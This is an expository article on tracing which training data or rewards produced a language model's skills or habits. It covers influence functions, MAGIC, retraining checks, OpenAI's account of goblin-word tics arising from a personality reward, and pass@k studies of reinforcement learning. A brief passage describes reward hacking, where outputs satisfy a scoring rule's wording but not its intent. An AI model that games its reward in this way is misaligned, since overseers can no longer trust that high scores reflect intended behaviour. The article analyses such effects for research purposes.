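Statisticians use influence functions to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point were given slightly more or less weight. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang established their use in neural networks in 2017. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) derives the formula as follows.

Start with a model whose weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of $R$ is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. If $L$ is the loss on a single example, the new minimum is where

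$$\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta) = 0$$

If $\epsilon$ is small, the weights move only a short distance $\Delta\theta$, over which the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Therefore

$$H\Delta\theta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

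The extra weight pulls the model towards a lower loss on $z$, and the model moves further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat. Usually we want the effect on some measurement $f$, such as the loss on a debugging problem. Multiplying by the gradient of $f$ gives the influence of $z$ on it:

$$I(z, f) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Each example contributes $1/N$ of the average loss, so to estimate the effect of removing one, we set $\epsilon = -1/N$.

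A simple example is a model that consists of one number, fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, the best value is the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon = -1/4$, so the formula predicts a change of $-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. Refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives 2.

The formula underestimates the change because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers, and the loss on the remaining three has less curvature. For a mean, if we remove a fraction $p$ of the data, the predicted change is exactly $1-p$ times the true one. The error is negligible if we remove one document in a billion, but the prediction is 10% too small if we remove a tenth of the data. Neural networks have no such simple rule. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves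 upwards in every direction around it, which is rarely true of a large network.

### Making the estimate affordable

The main expense is the Hessian. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. Most researchers who apply influence functions to language models approximate it, and Chen, Luo and Pan use a method called EK-FAC. This method assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, so that two much smaller tables can stand in for the large one:

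$$H \approx A \otimes S$$

$A$ records how the layer's inputs vary together, $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs, and $\otimes$ means multiplying each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. In this example, each small table has about 17 million entries, and inverting both gives the inverse of the large table. The independence assumption is often inaccurate, so EK-FAC keeps the main directions of curvature that the assumption implies but uses real gradients to measure how strongly the loss curves along each one.

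The product $H^{-1}\nabla f$ is the same for every training example, so the investigator calculates it once. Each example then requires one gradient and one multiplication. That is still a lot of computation for trillions of tokens, so Chen, Luo and Pan scored only the text the model trained on while the mechanism they were studying formed, and calculated gradients only for the weights of one attention head.

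### Following the actual training steps

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence of each example by differentiating through the actual training steps, so it doesn't need to assume that training ended at a minimum.

For example, suppose the one-number model starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example in turn. Training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 moves it to 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and then 6.0625. Without the 10 it would have stopped at 2.125, so the 10 contributed about 3.94. If the 10 had come first, the model would have moved to 5, 3, 2.5 and then 2.75. Without the 10 it would still have ended at 2.125, so the 10 would have contributed only 0.625, because each of the three later steps would have halved its effect.

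MAGIC does the same accounting for a neural network. Let $s_t$ be the state of training at step $t$, which includes the model's weights and any running averages that the training program keeps. Let $v$ be a list with an importance weight for every training example, and write one training step as $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, v)$. The calculation starts at the last step, $T$, with $\Delta_T = \nabla f(s_T)$, and works backwards:

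$$\beta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial v}\right)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}, \qquad \Delta_t = \left(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\right)^{\top}\Delta_{t+1}$$

$\Delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the final measurement to a small change in the state at step $t$, and $\beta_t$ is the influence each example had through that step. Adding up $\beta_t$ over all steps gives each example's influence on the finished model.

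The program needs every state in reverse order. Storing them all would take too much space, so it saves some and recomputes the others. In practice, each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. An investigator who wants separate results for 100 test questions would have to run the calculation 100 times, whereas the compute needed for EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of questions.

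MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes to the importance weights have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom address this by adjusting the procedure or by starting the calculation a few hundred steps into training, which leaves out the influence of all earlier data. Adjusting the procedure doesn't help an investigator whose training run is already over.

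### On average, or in this run

In the halfway model, the 10 contributed 3.94 in one run and 0.625 in another. Averaged over all 24 possible orders of the data, it contributes exactly 2. So an example's contribution to a particular run can differ from its average contribution under the same training procedure.

Ilyas and Engstrom point out that most attribution methods address only the average. Let $f$ be the measurement on a model retrained on altered data, and $\hat f$ the predicted value. The expected squared error over random seeds has two parts:

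$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better method can reduce the first term but not the second, which is the variation between models trained on the same data. Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data removes that variation, so the outcome depends only on the data. Ilyas and Engstrom call attribution in this setting single-model attribution. Applying a perfect single-model method to many seeds would also give the average, but the average wouldn't be enough to work out what happened in one run.

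To find out whether the transcripts taught this model to debug, an auditor needs to know how much they contributed in this training run, while a developer deciding whether to include them in the next model's training data needs to know their average contribution across runs.

### Comparing predictions with real retraining

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, measures how well an attribution method predicts the results of retraining. To calculate it, researchers:

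1. Remove a random share of the training data, often 1%, and repeat this to get many different reduced datasets.
2. Use the attribution method to predict a measurement, such as the loss on a test question, for a model trained on each one.
3. Train a model on each reduced dataset and take the measurement.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

A score of 1 means that the predictions put the reduced datasets in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means they did no better than chance. The score ignores the size of the errors. We can see this by removing each number in turn from the data whose mean is 4:

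| Number removed | Predicted mean | Mean after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

Every prediction is wrong, but the order is right, so the LDS is 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier and two language models. For Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, they repeated a round of fine-tuning with a random 1% of the examples removed each time. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while the older methods they tried, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because its predictions rely on effects growing in proportion to the amount of data removed.

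A high LDS is evidence that a method can predict the effect of removing a small random share of the data. It is much weaker evidence that the method can predict the effect of removing all the debugging transcripts, because that removes an entire kind of text.

### Which texts speed up induction heads

Chen, Luo and Pan applied influence functions to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. They trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights and saved checkpoints frequently while the heads formed. To measure a head's strength for the influence calculation, they gave the model random sequences that repeated and recorded how much the head raised the score of the correct next token.

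In the smallest model, the researchers scored all 1,024,000 text samples from 1,000 steps of training and picked the 100,000 that seemed to help the head most. Many were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML files and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". They then trained the models again, ignoring the selected samples or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring up to 10% of the samples delayed or held back the head's formation, and repeating them made it form sooner. Ignoring or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect.

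To identify what the selected texts had in common, they also had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the head's score by about 10% to 16% by the end of the measured period, even though the content was artificial. In the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model raised the score by about 10%, while those found with the largest model raised it by under 3%. This experiment is better evidence about the cause than a list of documents, because it tests whether the structure of the text matters apart from its content.

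In-context learning also improved or worsened along with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, but they acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible. Repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context through other components.

The method can also miss causes. It estimates a text's direct effect on one head, but the text could instead help an earlier head that this one depends on. In the model with 160 million weights, some heads became weaker while others became stronger, so following a single head may miss part of the skill.

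### Were those texts necessary or sufficient?

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude from the deletions that the selected samples are necessary for the heads to develop, and from the repetitions that the samples are sufficient, but both claims are too strong.

The models trained without the selected samples still formed induction heads and eventually reached similar scores, so the samples were not necessary for an induction head to form. They did affect how strong the head was at a given step. This helps explain why the head had formed by step 1,500 and not later, but not why the model has an induction head at all.

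The repetition experiment added copies of the samples to training data that would have produced the head anyway, so it shows that the copies sped up its formation. To test whether the samples were enough to produce the head, the researchers would have had to train on them alone, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same.

In another experiment, Chen, Luo and Pan ignored a random 95% of the samples while the head was forming, and its score still rose noticeably. About one in twenty of the influential samples presumably remained, so we can't conclude that the model could do without them, but the head didn't depend on a particular small set of documents. Influential samples were also spread evenly through the training data, and those from earlier or later periods worked about as well when the researchers swapped them in. They conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation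 and results from the training text as a whole.

The selected samples are contributing causes of when the head formed, by the standards set out earlier. Repetition in general might still be necessary for a head to form at all. Deleting the top 10% of samples can't test this, because the remaining text still repeats names and phrases.

### Tracing arithmetic as a model learns it

Explaining a mechanism is easier than explaining a skill that people would recognise as one. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained models with 86 and 152 million weights from scratch on equal amounts of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families:

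- **Worked examples** gave a problem, then the result after each step.
- **Primitive facts** were single operations such as "88 * 2 = 176".
- **Verbal procedures** described the steps in English.
- **Code traces** wrote them as lines of a program.

The training data included problems that required multiplying and then adding, but none that required adding and then multiplying. The test had 200 problems of the second type, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of them. The main model, with 152 million weights, solved all 200 within the first third of its training.

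Lee and colleagues first applied MAGIC to the entire training run of a model with 86 million weights. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the running quantity $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, doubling about every 140 to 175 steps. Over the run's 30,518 steps, this growth left 44.7% of the scores non-finite. Capping the size of $\Delta_t$ made the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Neither is distinguishable from chance, although with only 12 retrained models per seed, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

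They then asked a narrower question by starting from a checkpoint, training for 100 more steps on new text, and scoring only that text. For the 152-million-weight model, they checked the predictions with 48 reruns for each window:

| Start of the window | Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
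| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

For comparison, Lee and colleagues tried a method that takes less compute. It uses a single checkpoint and scores each piece of text by whether its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the test loss. Its ranking looked reasonable, with arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, but its LDS was 0.21 and 0.13 on two windows of the larger model and close to zero on four windows of the smaller one. A plausible list of influential documents is therefore poor evidence that an attribution method works.

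The windows explain less than the high scores suggest, because MAGIC traced the loss on the test problems, and accuracy barely changed within a window. The largest recorded increase was from one problem solved to eight. To explain the rise from 17 to 174, an investigator would need to connect many windows, and no one has shown that their results can be added together.

### Why the errors grow

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, examined a related group of methods that follow training step by step. They estimate the effect on a test loss $\ell_{\text{test}}$ of leaving example $z$ out of the update at step $t^*$ as

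$$\eta_{t^*}\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(z, \theta_{t^*})$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, $H_t$ is the Hessian at that step, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the effect unchanged. In the halfway model, the learning rate is one half and the Hessian is 1, so each later step halves the effect. In a neural network, some of these factors can enlarge an effect, which may be why Lee and colleagues' running quantity grew.

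Deng and colleagues distinguish three sources of error. One is a mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure. The formula above assumes that each update is the gradient times the learning rate, but most modern models use AdamW, which computes each weight's update from running averages of past gradients and their squares. Their formula for AdamW had a rank correlation with real retraining on GPT-2 of 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the learning rate, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for the old formula. The retraining in these tests left one example out of one update, so the figures aren't directly comparable with an LDS.

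The next source of error is the straight-line approximation at each step. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the remaining steps. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, even the AdamW formula's correlation fell from 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining source is the computer, including rounding errors and processors that don't always give identical results. Deng and colleagues found that its effect was relatively small, but better attribution methods can't remove it.

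They left MAGIC out of their analysis. It already follows the real optimiser, so it shouldn't have the mismatch with AdamW, but it also predicts along a straight line. Lee and colleagues say its failure over a whole run is consistent with this kind of accumulating error. In their smaller model, with a fixed amount of text per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The amount of text per step also affected the results, and they often changed it together with the number of steps, so we can't derive a safe number of steps for other models.

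Investigators can sometimes identify unreliable scores without retraining the model. Deng and colleagues estimated the error in each example's score from quantities calculated along the original training run. On small image classifiers, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. The method would need to be tested on a language model before investigators could rely on it for one.

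### Single passages and families of data

Even accurate scores may not apply to another run. Lee and colleagues scored identical 512-token blocks of text in runs with different batch sizes, optimisers or training settings, and the runs' rankings of those blocks had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better. The 5% of blocks that helped most in one run overlapped with the top 5% in another about as much as expected by chance.

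Chen, Luo and Pan, by contrast, report that the top samples for induction heads were highly consistent across seeds. They describe this as a test of randomness in their method, and it isn't clear how much of the training they repeated. The results may also depend on which capability is being traced. A file full of repeated strings could help an induction head form in almost any run, but thousands of similar arithmetic problems may be interchangeable, so that small differences in timing determine which one helps. Until someone tests both methods on the same runs, it seems safer to assume that a list of influential documents describes only the run it came from.

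Patterns for whole families were much more stable. Worked examples and primitive facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Worked examples would therefore seem to have either taught the skill or obstructed it, depending on which group of blocks one looked at. The average score within each family was close to zero, but the scores show that small changes to these families had large effects in both directions.

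To find out whether a family was useful overall, Lee and colleagues returned to the checkpoint at which the model solved 17 problems. They removed 3,200 of 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest eight times over, with three seeds for each case:

| Data removed | Share of most helpful 5% of blocks, relative to share of data | Share of most harmful 5%, relative to share of data | Problems solved after retraining |
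|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| A quarter of the web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

The worked examples were the only family written in the format of the test, so deleting them does not show that they are necessary for multi-step arithmetic. The model could already solve 17 problems before the deletion and none afterwards, so it may have stopped writing its answers in the expected way. Lee and colleagues found elsewhere that, on the same problems, their models scored up to 99% in some formats and at most 2% in ordinary English. Testing the retrained models in another format would help show whether they lost the skill or only the format.

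The effect of removing primitive facts was smaller but is easier to interpret. These problems did not share the test's format and had at most one operation each, yet the model solved 22 fewer test problems after they were removed than after random removal. This supports calling them a contributing cause, though all three seeds continued from the same original run. The gain from removing web text is harder to interpret because the removal also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data from 50% to 57%.

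### Data from earlier in training

Data from a short window of training can't show how earlier data prepared the model. Lee and colleagues pretrained one model with 86 million weights on web text and another on computer code. Neither dataset contained their arithmetic problems. They then trained both models on arithmetic for the same 800 steps. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, compared with 26 for the model pretrained on web text.

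MAGIC was accurate within the arithmetic phase of both models, with an LDS above 0.99, and worked examples had the greatest sensitivity in both. These results couldn't explain the difference between the models, because it was caused by data from before the window. The code seems to have affected how quickly the model learned arithmetic, but it didn't teach the skill by itself, since a model trained only on code solved none of the problems. The gap also narrowed when the researchers trained further from checkpoints taken shortly before each model's rise. After they removed random data, the models solved about 160 and 130 problems.

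The effect of the debugging transcripts might depend on earlier training in the same way. The transcripts could have taught the model to repair programs, while ordinary code it trained on months earlier determined whether this took 1,000 steps or 20,000.

### How large the models are

Researchers can trace influence in larger models than they can afford to retrain:

| Study | Largest model traced | Largest model checked by retraining |
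|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan | 7 billion weights | 160 million, while induction heads formed |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | About 2 billion | About 2 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Deng and colleagues | About 1 billion | About 1 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million | 152 million, trained from scratch |

Tracing one induction head in OLMo-2-7B, the model with 7 billion weights, took 384 hours of processing on a high-end chip. The top-ranked texts included repeated templates, tables and pieces of code. These look like the right kind of text, but Chen, Luo and Pan didn't retrain the model to check. The fine-tuning on Gemma-2B changed only a small set of added weights, so MAGIC's success there doesn't show that it would work for pretraining a model of that size.

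Checking predictions takes a large share of a small model's training compute, but could take a much smaller share of a large model's. The 48 reruns for each of Lee and colleagues' main windows processed about 1.3 billion tokens in total, or roughly 40% of what the model saw in training. If a frontier run had a million steps of equal size, 48 reruns of 100 steps each would use about half a percent of the run's compute, plus the compute needed to calculate the scores. The developer would need the checkpoint, the optimiser state and the exact data for those steps. Outsiders usually have none of these, since developers withhold most training data.

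### Matching the method to the claim

The choice of method depends on what the investigator wants to claim:

| Claim | Method |
|---|---|
| These documents are worth examining | Influence functions with EK-FAC, treating the results as leads |
| These passages affected this run between two nearby checkpoints | MAGIC on a short window, with an LDS from real reruns |
| These texts helped a particular mechanism form | Mechanistic data attribution, then deleting and repeating the texts, with random controls |
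| This kind of data contributes to the skill under this recipe | Removing the whole family and comparing with random removal over several seeds |
| The model would have lacked the skill without this data | Retraining from before the data first appeared, for long enough to catch late learning |
| This data guarantees the skill | Training with the data under many different conditions, since attribution scores can't establish this |

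For the debugging model, the developer should start by testing the effect of removing all the transcripts together. If they first appeared late in training, it can continue training copies of the model from an earlier checkpoint, some without the transcripts and others without an equal amount of random text. If the transcripts were present from the start, it must retrain from the beginning, probably with a smaller model. It should test the resulting models on broken programs that don't look like the transcripts. It should also train them well past step 61,000, so that it doesn't mistake a model that learns to debug late for one that never learns.

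## Tracing the change to reinforcement learning and its rewards

If the debugging skill had first appeared during reinforcement learning, there might be no transcripts to remove, because in this stage the model trains on its own scored outputs. In the earlier update rule, $w_{t+1} = U(w_t, d_t, r_t)$, the data $d_t$ now depend on the weights $w_t$, so changing one update also changes the text the model trains on afterwards. Influence scores leave out this effect because they are calculated with the rest of the training text held fixed. The possible causes are the rewards, the tasks, and any outputs of earlier models that the developer reused as training data.

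A common version of the update compares several outputs for the same prompt. If the model gives output $y_i$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_w(y_i \mid x)$, and that output earns reward $R_i$, the weights move roughly in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - \bar R)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward of the $n$ outputs. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. The average is 0.75, so the first answer gets a weight of +0.15 and the others get −0.05 each. The update pushes up every token in the first answer, including words that had nothing to do with its score. If all four answers score the same, the sum is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

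### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates how several generations of the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

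With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and a second analysis found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with the setting as without it:

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

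The setting's instructions to be playful with language partly explain this. Users who pick a nerdy style may also ask more about fantasy games. But the habit had grown from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training behind the setting.

The team then audited the rewards. It took outputs the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words. Because the team compared outputs for the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks that call for such words more than others.

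This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations. The team tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without those instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The team concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them.

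OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training makes the model more likely to use the words. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

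OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the setting. OpenAI also instructed Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

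A habit can persist after the reward that caused it is removed, if each new model starts by imitating the last one's answers. Suppose a reward doubles the share of answers containing a certain word with each generation, from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. If the developer then removes the reward, the next model still learns from its fine-tuning data to use the word in 0.8% of answers.

### How well the evidence supports the account

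Most of the evidence consists of comparisons:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions are concentrated in the Nerdy setting | Shares of responses and mentions | Comparison between different users |
| The Nerdy reward scored creature words higher | Outputs for the same task | Comparison with the task held fixed |
| The habit spread beyond the setting | Parallel rise during training | Comparison over time |
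| Reused outputs reinforced the habit | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | A search for the words |
| Retiring the setting reduced mentions | A drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Intervention on the product, after training |
| Removing the reward and filtering the data reduces the habit | No figures | Two interventions made together |

The audit is stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation because reinforcement learning is designed to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If the Nerdy reward gave creature words higher scores, and other rewards didn't cancel the difference, we should expect more creature words. But OpenAI doesn't report how large the differences were, or how many datasets and rewards it examined. For example, 16 out of 21 datasets would be 76.2%. A reward unrelated to goblins would score outputs with goblins higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1% of the time,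 but if the team had checked 20 such rewards, there would be a 24% chance that at least one did. A fluke is less likely here because the team already suspected the personality training.

It's also unclear whether the reward responded to the creatures or to something that came with them, such as a playful tone. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes outputs that satisfy the wording of a scoring rule but violate its intended meaning, and attributes them to vague criteria. A rule that asked for playful language could have had this effect, but OpenAI doesn't say how its reward worked. An investigator could find out without any training by taking a high-scoring answer, changing "a little goblin in the code" to "a little glitch in the code", and scoring it again. If the score stays the same, goblins were spreading along with playfulness, and removing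 only the word "goblin" would still allow other creatures, such as pigeons, to appear.

The parallel rise is weaker evidence because the Nerdy reward could have raised mentions in both conditions, but so could another reward or a batch of fine-tuning data that applied to both. GPT-5.5's goblins could likewise have come from the reused outputs, from the old reward if training still included it, or from both. The search of the fine-tuning data shows that the words were there, but not how much they contributed.

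Retraining could separate these causes. Four runs from the same starting checkpoint would be enough for a first answer:

| | Reused outputs left in | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **Nerdy reward kept** | The original recipe | Tests whether the reward is enough to bring the habit back |
| **Nerdy reward removed** | Tests whether the old outputs are enough to keep it going | Tests whether something else produces it |

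Researchers would need to test each run with and without the Nerdy instructions. If mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy setting became just as common without the reward, the transfer explanation would be wrong. Researchers would need to repeat only the post-training, which took a small part of Olmo 3's total training time.

Two papers offer small examples of such comparisons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score of 11.51 for Qwen3-4B, an open model, before reinforcement learning. Training under one reward scheme raised the score to 13.58, while the paper's own scheme lowered it to 7.52. The two schemes also ordered the tasks differently, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which four runs use the same data, number of steps, seed and hardware, and differ only in their rewards.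 One run gets random rewards. If it improves as much as the others on some measure, the paper withdraws its claim that the reward taught the model anything on that measure.

OpenAI's account makes a good case that the Nerdy reward contributed to the habit. It doesn't establish that the reward was necessary, and OpenAI doesn't try to show that the reward was sufficient.

### From a habit to an ability

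Mentioning goblins is a propensity. Earlier models could already write the word, so OpenAI only had to explain why later ones wrote it more often. To explain a capability such as debugging, we also have to know whether the model had it before reinforcement learning began. A reward audit is less informative here because a reward for working repairs is supposed to score them higher, and confirming that it does doesn't explain how the model produced its first working repair.

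Researchers approach this question by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, a test with a single attempt will make this look like a new skill. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret a comparison between the trained model and the base model. If the trained model is ahead on one attempt but not on hundreds, training has mainly made existing solutions more likely. If it solves problems that the base model can't solve with the same large number of attempts, training has expanded the range of problems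 it can solve.

### Evidence that training amplifies existing skills

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for models trained with automatic checks on mathematics, code and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

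With enough attempts, a model can guess the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand what it could solve.

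In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) studied 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and split their gains into three parts. Finishing means answering within the output length limit, reliability means being right more often after finishing, and reach means solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight finished attempts. Yang subtracts the reverse cases, in which only the base model succeeded. Under tight limits, finishing made up 82% of the change. When the base models had enough room to finish, most of the gain was reliability. Reach did not exceed 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

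Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model seemed to solve, and just five held up as real advances in physics. Many of the other apparent advances disappeared when the base model had more attempts. This is useful evidence that reach is rare, but Yang defined reach strictly. If the base model never got a problem right but ran out of space on even one of its eight attempts, Yang counted the improvement as a change in behaviour. All 20 models also started from bases that already reasoned at length, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

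### Evidence that training can create new ones

In the version of the update described above, the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because every attempt scores zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, avoided this by changing the reward. They invented a programming language for a puzzle game, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each, and training with a reward for fully correct programs made no progress.

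The researchers then started with partial credit, rewarding the model for each test its program passed. Fully correct programs remained under 1% of its outputs, but that was enough for the model to sometimes earn the pass-or-fail reward. After they switched back to that reward, the model made little progress for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The model and puzzles were the same with both reward schemes, so this is direct evidence that the staged reward produced the skill under that training recipe. An investigator who looked only at the reward in use when the skill appeared would have missed the partial credit that made it possible.

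Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pretraining as well. Their models had 100 million weights and learned from artificial problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but didn't increase the share they could solve in 128 attempts. Training them on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, helped them solve more problems of that length and more with 15 to 20 operations. Problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

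The same study varied how much of the pretraining data used an unfamiliar setting for the problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was zero or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning didn't transfer the skill to that setting. At 1%, it did. In Mackie's terms, the early exposure and the later rewards were both necessary parts of the same set of conditions, and it would be a mistake to ask which was the real cause.

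Agents that use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning than models that answer directly. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested models on questions that take two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77 of 100 questions and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. Supervised fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems lowered the number to 73. The reinforcement learning model solved five questions that the base model didn't and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of training is harder to attribute to chance, since the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that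 the fine-tuned model didn't, and the reverse happened once.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did with 16. This large gain doesn't settle whether the skill was new, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with their trained versions.

### Why the results disagree

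One reason is that ordinary reinforcement learning may add new solutions while losing old ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it in 256. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256 (the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts), but can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

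They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more went from solvable to unsolved. When they restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model could be trained on these problems because their version of the update penalises wrong answers even when every attempt fails. Their full method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a 30-problem competition, for a gain of three problems. On the other three benchmarks, the result was within half a point of the base model's. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise reports three problems solved by a model trained with its new objective but not by the base model or a model trained the standard way.

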